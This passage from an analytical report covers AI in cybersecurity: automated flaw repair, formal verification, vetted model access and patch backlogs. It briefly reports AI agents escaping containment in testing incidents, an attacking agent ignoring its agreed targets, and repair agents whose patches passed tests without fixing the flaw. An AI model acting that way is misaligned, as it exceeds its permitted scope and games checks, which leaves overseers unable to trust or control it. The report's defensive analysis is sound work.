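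Nine weeks later, on April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI found that it could complete a simulated 32-step attack. Most of its attempts failed, so the judgement arguably remained true, because of the word "reliably", until a newer version succeeded more often than not. If only real attacks count, the judgement stopped being true by the autumn at the latest, when agents attacked company websites and Google reported on exploit_agent.

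Bengio and colleagues had close links to the people producing the evidence, since AISI, which ran the April test, also provided part of the secretariat for their report. The delay came mainly from how the report was produced. More than 100 experts contributed, several groups reviewed the drafts, and the report used evidence published before December 2025. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete grows by about a third in the two months between the end of November and publication. An annual report on this subject will therefore be out of date for much of the time people use it.

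The same paper's judgements about the past have held up better. According to the paper, AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes in 2024 and 2025. Its contribution to the theft of data and passwords was limited, and it was secondary to other causes in the development of attack tools. This fits the ledger, in which most entries from those years show AI assisting a person.

### What security staff and executives report

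Surveys can reach people who deal with attacks that never become public. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consultancy Accenture, uses answers from 804 people in 92 countries. The respondents include 316 chief information security officers, 105 chief executives, other senior executives, academics, and leaders from civil society and the public sector. The survey ran from August 25 to October 1, 2025, before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign and well before Mythos Preview.

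| Statement | Share | What the answer records |
|---|---|---|
| Digital fraud affected the respondent or someone in their network in the past 12 months | 73% | Experience, with or without AI |
| The organisation uses AI tools for security | 77% | Practice |
| The organisation checks the security of AI tools before deploying them | 64% | Practice |
| Risks from AI vulnerabilities increased in the past year | 87% | Impression |
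| AI will be the most significant driver of change in security in the coming year | 94% | Expectation |

The largest figures therefore measure what people expect or perceive, and none of the five measures how many organisations had suffered an attack that used AI. The fraud question comes closest to counting attacks, but it doesn't mention AI. It also covers the respondent's personal and professional contacts, so many respondents can answer yes because of the same well-connected victim.

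The Forum asked survey respondents whether each of seven risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same. More respondents reported an increase in AI vulnerabilities (87%) than in any other risk, including fraud and phishing (77%) and the exploitation of software flaws (58%). The Forum's summary states that 87% identified AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing risk, but the Forum did not ask how fast each risk was growing.

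Security chiefs worried less about AI than chief executives did. Chief executives ranked AI vulnerabilities second among the risks to their organisations, after fraud. Security chiefs' top three concerns were ransomware, supplier disruption and the exploitation of software flaws. The two views may be compatible, since AI can make ransomware and exploitation worse without being listed as a separate risk.

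Some comparisons between subgroups use very few people. The Forum reports that AI vulnerabilities were the top concern for chief executives of highly resilient organisations but ranked fourth for those of insufficiently resilient ones. It doesn't state how many people were in each group, but the percentages it publishes match groups of 27 and 16. Such small groups can't support a general claim that resilient organisations are more alert to AI.

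The share of organisations that check AI tools before deployment rose from 37% to 64% between World Economic Forum surveys. The Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had only 321 qualified participants, and the Forum did not track the same people between years. The increase is too large for chance alone, but part of it may come from a different mix of organisations.

These surveys involve both sellers and buyers of security products and services, and both have reasons to emphasise a growing threat. Accenture sells security services, and the partners of the Forum's cybersecurity centre include Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. Many respondents buy such products and have to justify their budgets, though this does not mean that they answered dishonestly.

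CyberEdge Group's *2026 Cyberthreat Defense Report* (2026) likewise has commercial sponsors. The survey covered 1,200 security staff in 17 countries in November and December 2025. Cynet, a security company that distributes the report, gives a margin of error of three percentage points. That margin accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, not for leading questions or differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't. The survey also excluded organisations with fewer than 500 employees, so it would have missed the pump maker and most other small firms with little security staff.

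### Attackers first, defenders perhaps later

The National Academies judged that AI favours attackers in the near term, because their work is easier to speed up, and may favour defenders later. Its review compares the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected computers to the internet faster than they learned to protect them. Security improved only after serious incidents led to better software practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance.

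A private family fund paid for the review, which gives it some distance from companies that sell AI or security products. It was a rapid consultation, and the National Academies state that it contains no formal findings, conclusions or recommendations, so it is best read as informed opinion about the balance between attack and defence. According to the review, there are no widely accepted ways to assess AI's abilities in either or to track how they change.

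The National Academies' judgement is hard to test because they give no date for the end of the near term and make the defenders' advantage depend on sustained investment and coordination. If that advantage never arrives, one could always blame insufficient investment or coordination. The rise in exploited flaws that Google counted in 2026 fits the first half of the judgement, but Google's figures don't show how much of the rise AI caused.

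Many other experts expect attackers to gain first, but they rely on the same small set of company reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be. Bengio and colleagues, for example, cite Anthropic's disputed estimate of how much of the work AI did in the espionage campaign. If that estimate is wrong, everyone who relied on it has made the same error. The NCSC also uses classified intelligence, which may be more independent, but outsiders can't check it.

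Forecasts can be vague even when they include numbers. Guo and colleagues' respondents gave percentages for how far AI would tilt the balance towards attackers, but the balance has no defined unit, so no later observation could show that they were wrong. A forecast that people could check would name a quantity, a date and a probability. An expert might give a 70% chance that Google will count an average of more than 25 exploited flaws a month in 2027, compared with 17.6 a month in the first eight months of 2026. The expert could express the second half of the National Academies' judgement as the probability that the count will be lower in 2032 than in 2027, even though there will be more software to attack.

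## Trials of automated repair, safer languages and proof

Forecasts that AI will eventually favour defenders depend on defenders removing flaws faster than attackers find them. Fixing flaws is now slower than finding them, since maintainers have patched only a small share of those that Anthropic reported. Researchers are therefore testing whether AI can write the repairs, rewrite programs in languages that prevent common flaws, or prove that a program doesn't contain them.

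### How automated repair works

A repair system usually starts from a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program fail. The input may come from a fuzzer, or from a language model that has read the code and found a way to reach a suspicious line. A model then uses the crash report and the surrounding code to diagnose the failure and write a patch.

The system rebuilds the program with the patch and reruns the failing input. It also runs the project's own tests to see whether everything else still works. If a check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again. Some systems also fuzz the repaired program for a few minutes or ask a second model to judge the patch.

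### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA and its health counterpart ARPA-H tested such systems in a two-year competition, the AI Cyber Challenge. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. The finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, on challenges built from real open-source programs such as curl. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them newly written so that they would not be in the models' training data. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that made the program fail earned up to two.

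The results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and from a later study of the full competition records by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*:

| Measure | Result in the final |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found by at least one team | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched by at least one team | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 18 according to DARPA; 25 according to Zhang and colleagues |
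| Real flaws patched | 11 according to DARPA; 12 according to Zhang and colleagues |
| Average time to submit a patch | 45 minutes |
| Average cost | About $152 per successful task |

At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws in the final, so some accounts still give the lower rates of 77% found and 61% patched.

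The $152 in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* is an average over four kinds of success, including finding an input that makes a program fail and correctly judging someone else's bug report, so it is not the price of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. One team working alone would probably pay less per patch, because several teams often repaired the same flaw.

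Reliability mattered more than clever methods in the competition. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, largely because its system kept running after its closest rivals' systems had stopped. Another system produced more than 1,200 failing inputs for a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. In laboratory tests after the competition, an ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

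### Patches that pass their tests and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws, along with the failing inputs, to two simpler repair agents, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but two human reviewers rejected the patches for 20 of them (38%). The other agent's patches passed the checks for 57 flaws, and the reviewers rejected the patches for 26 of those (46%).

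Many of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Other patches broke something that no test covered. One made an image library produce the wrong colours at edges. Another was meant to stop files in an archive from escaping their folder, but it also rewrote harmless links. A third prevented a crash by deleting a command that released memory, so the program would slowly use more and more memory.

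If a repaired program no longer fails on the input that exposed the flaw, that shows only that one route to the flaw is closed. A project's tests cover only behaviour that somebody thought to check. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes in their repairs, but the same tests would still miss those that remain.

More checking helps systems avoid wrong patches. Shellphish, a team whose system fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes, submitted no wrong patches in the final, though it may also have repaired easier flaws. Team Atlanta got 84% of its patches right, and the team FuzzingBrain got 23%. Human review is more thorough but much slower. Running the two simpler agents cost $341 in total, while reviewing their patches took two person-weeks.

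### CodeMender and later results

Acceptance by a project's maintainers is better evidence for a fix than a passed test, because maintainers know what the program is supposed to do. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that in six months its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. The figure leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often CodeMender fails.

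In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for fuzzing open-source software. Maintainers of C and C++ projects can now receive a patch with the report of a memory flaw (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). Google's engineers still review the patches, which Kilian and Ingram describe as a temporary measure. Maintainers have received so many poor AI-written patches that reviewing them can take more work than the good ones save. Some projects refuse all AI-written code, and Google does not send them patches.

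Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* reports that Google now also offers the agent to businesses. Businesses may benefit more easily than volunteers because they can pay their own engineers to review the patches.

After the competition, DARPA offered the finalists up to $10,000 for each important project they helped to secure, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One team, FuzzingBrain, whose patches had often been wrong in the final, later reported 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 of them, and 36 now have fixes in released versions. The share fixed is far higher than for Anthropic's reports, but maintainers can handle 62 reports much more easily than thousands.

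### Languages that rule out memory errors

Changing the programming language can remove a whole class of flaws, while repair fixes them one at a time. In C, a program can reserve 96 bytes for a message and then write 400, as FreeBSD's file-sharing service did. It can also release a piece of memory and keep writing to it after another part of the program has started using it. Either mistake may let an attacker overwrite data that the program relies on.

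Rust prevents both. It checks each position in a list against the list's length and stops the program before it can write past the end. Its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. Programmers can bypass these protections in sections marked "unsafe", which some low-level tasks require.

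Rewriting old programs used to be too expensive for most owners. AI agents translated Bun into Rust in 11 days, which shows how far the cost has fallen. The agents made many errors but kept revising until the tests passed, so their raw failure rate matters little. It is more useful to measure how often a finished version behaves differently from the original.

In an experiment from October 2026, Anthropic's researchers used AI to write a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language and compared it with CPython, the standard interpreter, which is written in C. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the two gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The remaining differences, roughly 850, were all known special cases.

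This was a new program rather than a line-by-line translation, and Python's behaviour is unusually well documented. An old hospital system, by contrast, may have few tests and no description of what it should do. Agents could translate it into Rust that compiles, but nobody could easily tell whether it still handled every appointment correctly.

A safer language also leaves many flaws in place, as the AI Cyber Challenge shows. Java prevents most memory errors too, yet Java programs contained 23 of the planted flaws and 12 of the 18 real flaws that DARPA counted. These included endless loops and file names that let an attacker reach forbidden folders. Such flaws can be harder to find automatically. The ordinary fuzzer found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, partly because it had worse starting examples for Java. Researchers have also begun to use AI agents to look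 for flaws in Rust code. *rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026) describes an agent-assisted search of popular Rust packages and of larger programs such as the Rust parts of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome.

Owners who can't replace their C code can add some of the same protection to it. CodeMender has added notes to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, that specify how much memory each address refers to. The compiler uses these notes to insert checks that stop the program before it writes past the end of that memory. Google DeepMind says these checks would have blocked an exploit for a serious flaw found in libwebp in 2023, according to Particle News' *DeepMind Introduces CodeMender, an Autonomous Agent to Fix Software Vulnerabilities*. An attacker could no longer use that flaw to take over the program but could still crash it, which may be serious if the program controls a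 pump.

### Proving a property

Formal verification can cover every input at once. It requires a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do, and a proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step of the proof.

Suppose a program reserves 96 bytes, numbered 0 to 95, for an incoming message of n bytes. It rejects the message if n is greater than 96. Otherwise it copies the bytes one by one to positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to n − 1. The property to prove is that **for any n, the program writes only to positions 0 to 95**.

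If n is greater than 96, the program writes nothing, so the property holds. If n is 96 or less, the last position is at most 96 − 1 = 95, so the property also holds. The proof covers every length, whereas a tester could try thousands and still miss the one that fails. If the programmer had allowed messages of 97 bytes by mistake, the last byte would go to position 96, the second step would be false, and the checker would reject the proof.

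This checking makes proofs unusually suitable for language models. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Once the checker accepts a proof, nobody has to read it to know whether it is right, as they would with a patch.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of C. Its proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

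Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz. A fuzz test is a short program that passes an input to a library and checks for a failure. The project turned each test into a specification that covered every input up to 64 megabytes instead of only the inputs tried. Claude then had to prove that the program would always finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

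EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 tests. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proof, or some 600,000 for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. The method works only because a computer can check the proofs, which are too long for any team to read.

A proof can't succeed while the program has a flaw that breaks the property being proved, so attempting one also exposes flaws. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of flaws that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library that reads structured text files. Proof could also solve part of the problem with automated repair, because after a patch it can show that no input of the stated size causes a crash, rather than only that one failing input no longer does. But it would not reveal that the patch had spoiled an image's colours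 unless the specification described the correct colours.

For the same reason, the comparison with seL4 makes the new project look better than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that a library doesn't fail. A library that returned the wrong answer every time could still pass. In one case Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. *Who Watches the Watchers*, by kirancodes, reports a separate project in which ten agents wrote and proved their own version of zlib.

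### What the proofs leave out

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the program and its computer, and the model can be wrong. Suppose the 96-byte program stores the combined length of a message's two parts in a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255. Parts of 200 and 100 bytes total 300, but the stored number wraps round to 44, so the program accepts the message and writes far past the end of the buffer. A safety proof that assumed ordinary arithmetic would still pass the checker.

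Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss how the head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 restate some of Anthropic's software in a language for proofs, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They accept that the flaws were real but point out that such a proof covers the restated version, which may differ from the program users run.

Anthropic and Theorem avoided this gap by working on compiled machine code, so they did not have to trust a restatement or a compiler. But they used code for RISC-V processors, which are much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. Their proofs therefore don't automatically apply to the x86 versions, although the fixes help everyone who installs them. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, which Leip believes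 is the first published proof of its kind.

OpenNET notes that the proofs for the 123 libraries also don't cover programs that do several things at once, components that load only while the program is running, or faulty hardware. If a memory chip changes a stored number by itself, the program can fail even though its proof is correct.

Specifications are now harder to get right than proofs. A program that rejected every message would satisfy the 96-byte property but be useless. AI can draft specifications too. ScienceToStartup summarises a test in which Claude Code wrote arguably valid ones for 98.8% of a set of problems, though a stricter automatic comparison accepted only 81.3%. The gap shows how hard it is to decide whether a specification is right, even for benchmark problems. Before a computer can check a hospital's booking system, someone has to decide what the system should do.

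Program size is another obstacle. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor considers widely used programs of under 200,000 lines of code the safer investments. Many important libraries are that small, but the network tool Wireshark, which the AI Cyber Challenge used, has 4.9 million lines.

Proofs also can't prevent attacks that don't rely on a flaw in the code. A fully verified email program would still have delivered the false invoice to the pump maker's clerk, and a verified banking system would have carried out the transfers that Arup's employee ordered.

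### Whether defenders need agents that attack

Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders must also build agents that can hack. Developers can filter dangerous material out of training data, but an agent can still work out an attack from general knowledge of programming. Refusals and filters don't restrain someone who runs an open-weight model. Defenders therefore can't count on keeping such agents from attackers, and they need agents of their own to find out which flaws an attacker would use.

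Under the proposal's safeguards, developers would test each version of the attacking agent and give it more freedom only according to its measured abilities. The agent would work only in isolated cyber ranges that record every action. Patches, tests and purely defensive agents trained on the results could leave the range, but the attacking agent could not.

Events since they published this in February 2026 support their forecast more than their safeguards. They expected criminals to adopt AI agents even if the agents were unreliable, and the campaigns that autumn confirmed this. But the testing incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that even two of the best-funded AI companies could not reliably contain their agents, so a smaller organisation with its own range may do no better.

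Attackers can also download what defenders publish, as they did with ARTEX. This is a strong argument against publishing complete attack agents, though Zhuo and colleagues don't propose doing so. Even their defensive results carry some risk, because a test that checks a repair may contain the input that triggers the flaw, and an attacker could use that input against anyone who has not installed the patch.

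Much defensive work doesn't require a complete attack. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge needed only an input that made a program fail, and a proof needs no attack at all. Anthropic's comparison of its models showed that crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to publish their systems, which helps attackers find flaws but doesn't help them with the rest of an intrusion.

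Agents that can complete an attack are most useful for deciding which flaws to repair first and for testing whole networks. At the pump maker, an attacking agent could have found the path to the customer records through a forgotten server, an old flaw and a stored administrator's password, which no patch-writing system would have found. A testing company could run the agent on its own computers and give the pump maker only the list of weaknesses, so the pump maker wouldn't need its own copy. The testing company would still have to keep the agent within the agreed targets, which the agent in the trial by Yu and colleagues often ignored.

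## Limiting access to models and speeding up defence

A model that can find a way into a company's network is useful to both the company's own security testers and criminals. Developers can try to give the testers access first. How much this helps depends on what defenders do with the extra time and how soon their fixes reach vulnerable machines.

### Restricted release and vetted access

Under restricted release, a developer gives a model only to organisations it has chosen, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Vetted access is less strict. Anyone can use the model, but the developer screens people who want help with sensitive security work and relaxes the model's refusals for those it approves.

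Developers check who is making a request because the request itself often doesn't reveal its purpose. An engineer testing a patch and a criminal attacking an unpatched server may both ask for an input that triggers the flaw. Hugging Face ran into this problem while investigating the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. According to Aspen Digital, part of a US policy organisation called the Aspen Institute, the safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse the evidence. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

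Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security tools and access rules, shows how vetting works in practice. OpenAI has three tiers:

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Any user | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Approved companies |
| Intended work | Reviewing and patching code | Sorting reported flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Authorised attacks on systems, research on vulnerabilities |
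| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects, and it must also be switched on for the request. Companies that connect their own software to GPT-6 Cyber must do so from network addresses on an approved list, which makes a stolen access key harder to use. Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers.

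OpenAI can check that a company exists and look for signs of misuse, but it can't easily tell whether a network's owner has agreed to have it tested. An intruder inside an approved company might also be able to use that company's access. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes OpenAI's programme as more open than Anthropic's approach of tightly restricting Mythos. Wider access reaches more defenders, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal.

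### What a head start is worth

If defenders fix a flaw before attackers have an equally good model, attackers cannot use that model to find the flaw on machines that have the fix. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that defenders had "a limited window", which Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes as a matter of months. Many signatories sell AI or security services, but Mosk's study of Project Glasswing gives independent evidence that early access helps large firms find more flaws.

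The head start has to be long enough for defenders to fix flaws as well as find them. The Glasswing firms previously took about 110 days to repair a flaw, and Verizon puts the median time to install a fix at 43 days. Together, that is 153 days, or about five months. If open-weight models catch up in four months, a typical organisation would still be exposed to a flaw that defenders found on the first day. If they take seven months, defenders would have to find the flaw within the first two months.

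This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different sets of flaws. But it shows that protecting systems a month sooner helps defenders about as much as restricting access to the model for another month.

### Open-weight models

Aspen Digital criticises the US government for concentrating on restricting access to models when operators of critical infrastructure need help defending themselves. It argues that restrictions will become less effective as open-weight models approach the abilities of closed ones. Because open-weight models are only months behind, this argument is strong against relying on restrictions permanently, but weaker against a temporary restriction that is only meant to gain those months.

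Vetting also does not stop an attacker who downloads a model and removes its safeguards. One reply is that the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for running Kimi K3. Most users would therefore rent the model from a hosting company, which can check its customers, keep records and limit use.

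That would stop some criminals, but a state or a well-funded group can rent the processors and run the model itself. Smaller models need much less hardware, and the attackers who used ARTEX mostly chose cheap DeepSeek models. Access rules do little to stop such attackers, so defenders have to fix flaws faster and limit what an intruder can reach.

### Countries and firms left out

Restrictions can also leave some defenders worse off than their attackers. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that officials acted after someone found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

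Two weeks later, the department exempted some trusted partners from the rule for the more specialised model. International users of the more widely available model regained access on July 1. Meanwhile, defenders abroad had lost a tool, while criminals could still use open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country can be shut out of the best models for defence while its attackers have models that are nearly as good. A small firm that can't pass a developer's vetting faces the same problem.

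Governments can reduce this harm while keeping restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski want the United States to publish its criteria, and they want developers to build schemes that preserve access for security agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries. In September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to the Ukrainian government to protect civilian infrastructure. Such access still depends on a foreign company and its government. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store a capable open-weight model and own the computers needed to run it, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

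Such a model could review code, sort alarms and help decide which patches to install first, though it would be less capable than the best models available to attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from a single episode. They also think a country with little money would gain more from better patching and password security than from training its own model.

### The reported request to pause cryptography research

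Governments may also want to restrict research itself. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause work that could help break encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA that they were progressing much faster than expected. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies paused. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

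In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They announced no pause and defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that other countries have AI laboratories too. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, interprets this as opposition to restricting such research.

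The statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, including time to prepare before anyone publishes a dangerous result, but opposes slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a scheme because many people have tried to break it and failed. A mathematical discovery may not stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause might only let an adversary find the weakness first. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, as the article discloses.

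The argument is strongest for schemes that already have replacements. In July, before the reported request, Matthew Green called this an ideal time for AI to get good at breaking cryptography, because organisations are already moving to new schemes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Two companies also found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could.

There is still a case for pausing the research, because a pause would produce no new findings to steal and replacing a broken scheme takes years. Continuing is safer only if the companies can keep their findings secret, which outsiders have no way to check.

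### Reports waiting for repair

Discovery is no longer the main bottleneck for ordinary software flaws. By November 2, 2026, maintainers had patched 12% of the findings they had received from Anthropic, and almost 4,460 had no known patch. The patched share of serious flaws reported by late May was 14%. The two figures cover different ranges of severity, but they don't show repair catching up.

Some of the waiting reports may be duplicates or mistakes, but somebody still has to read them. If each needed four hours to check and fix, the backlog would take about 17,800 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work, and volunteers would have to do much of it.

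Patch the Planet, a project that OpenAI runs with the security company Trail of Bits, aims to reduce this load. Experts check the AI's findings, then develop and test patches before the maintainers review them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 issues in 65 projects and 661 patches, 458 of which maintainers have accepted. About 24% of the issues have an accepted patch, twice the share for Anthropic's reports. The comparison is rough, since the projects differ and some of OpenAI's issues may turn out not to be flaws. But it fits the idea that a tested patch helps a maintainer more than a report alone.

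Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, can add to maintainers' workload. They made most sense when finding a flaw was the hard part. Now that anyone can generate a plausible report in minutes, a reward attracts people who submit reports without checking them. The maintainers of curl stopped paying bounties in January 2026 for this reason. A project could instead pay for accepted patches, or require an input that reproduces the failure. Requiring such an input would exclude some real logic flaws, which are harder to demonstrate automatically.

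The CVE register of known software flaws now accepts entries from more organisations, but an entry doesn't make anyone responsible for fixing the flaw. In July, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to coordinate fixes. Aspen Digital welcomes it but finds too little public detail on how it will check patches and decide which are urgent. A CISA directive already gives federal agencies a way to rank flaws, based on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how much damage it would do. A hospital with two IT staff could use the same criteria.

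### From a fix to a protected user

Faster repair and faster installation both matter. In the 153-day example, installing patches within two days would reduce the total to 112 days, halving the repair time instead would reduce it to 98, and doing both would reduce it to 57.

Automatic updates are the simplest way to speed up installation, because they don't rely on people reading a warning. They can also spread a faulty update to millions of machines, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. A software maker can limit this risk by sending an update to 1% of users first and watching for crashes. But if attackers need only a day to turn the patch into an exploit, a gradual release over two weeks leaves some users exposed for up to 13 days. Makers therefore need tests good enough to let them release urgent fixes within hours.

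Open-source maintainers need money as well as access to models. OpenAI has committed $17 million in model credits and direct support to open-source security. Credits can pay for a draft patch, but a person who knows the program still has to decide whether to accept it. Paying maintainers for regular hours would directly support this review.

Disclosure deadlines pressure slow software makers to fix flaws, because the finder publishes the details when time runs out. A deadline shorter than Project Zero's 90 days makes sense if attackers with similar models are likely to find the same flaw soon. But if volunteers have hundreds of reports waiting, a shorter deadline may only mean that more flaws are published before they are fixed. A fairer rule would give large companies less time than volunteers and limit how many reports a finder can send to a small project at once.

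Project Zero has also tried publicly naming the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. This gives companies that build on the product time to prepare for the fix. Attackers also learn where to look, which may matter more now that searching for flaws takes little effort.

None of these measures helps a device whose manufacturer no longer makes updates. Its owner has to replace it and, until then, keep it on a separate network with as few connections as possible. A hospital may find it difficult to isolate a scanner that has to send images to doctors' computers. Replacement also takes years of budgeting, so owners need an inventory of these devices well before attackers find them.

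### AI in detection and response

Some intrusions will succeed before a patch arrives, so defenders also use AI to notice and stop them. Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies selling monitoring services say AI has cut their investigations from hours to minutes. They also cite IBM's 2024 study of data breaches, in which organisations that extensively used security AI and automation saved an average of more than $2 million per breach. These organisations may also have more staff, better backups and newer systems, so the study doesn't show how much of the saving came from AI.

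In July 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about, in time for it to be patched before they could use it. This account comes from Google itself, and a single success doesn't show how often the method works.

Defenders also have to respond quickly. Aspen Digital describes a ransomware attack in which an AI agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds, without human direction. No hospital employee could read an alarm and isolate a machine that quickly, but an automatic system would sometimes isolate machines by mistake. A detector that examines ten million events a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000 would raise 100 false alarms a day, and a hospital that disconnected a machine each time would soon have to turn patients away. The hospital could instead let the system cancel logins automatically, since an employee can restore one in a minute,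 and require a person to approve disconnecting medical equipment.

### Hospitals, local governments and small firms

Organisations with few security staff would gain the most from cheap help but are the least able to use it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support over six months in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and non-profits can register. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* describes a separate agreement that waives licence fees, normally $15 per user per month, and halves usage charges for US federal, state, local and tribal governments.

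Lack of expertise is an obstacle as well as price. Aspen Digital points out that many defenders have never researched vulnerabilities and can't judge what a model's output means. A town that receives 500 possible flaws from a free tool may be no safer if nobody can tell which five matter. Aspen Digital wants CISA to provide worked examples and training with the tools, and to deliver them through groups that already support local organisations, such as university cybersecurity clinics.

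The pump maker would probably benefit most if someone else handled its security. Its software suppliers could install updates automatically, and a shared security service could monitor its network at night. Daybreak's ban on passing access to customers makes this harder, although OpenAI has a separate programme for security companies that build its models into their services.

### What researchers still need to measure

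The most useful missing figure is how long each flaw takes to fix, from the day the software maker learns of it to the day users have the fix. Software makers could publish the date they learned of each flaw and the share of users who had the fix after one, seven and 30 days. Researchers could then see which stage of this process AI has shortened and which users are still waiting for fixes.

Researchers can't yet judge how well vetting works. They would need to know how many legitimate applicants a developer rejects, how many approved accounts attackers misuse, and how often people who fail the vetting switch to an open-weight model. To judge detection, they would need to know how many attacks it stops, how many false alarms it raises, and how much disruption automatic responses cause.

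Researchers could use OpenAI's subsidies to measure how much AI helps small organisations. If more towns and hospitals apply than the programme can support at once, OpenAI could choose the first group by lottery. Researchers could then compare this group with those still waiting, using outside scans and the same monitoring for both to measure how quickly they install patches and how many intrusions they suffer. Without equal monitoring, the group with AI might appear to suffer more attacks because it notices more of them.
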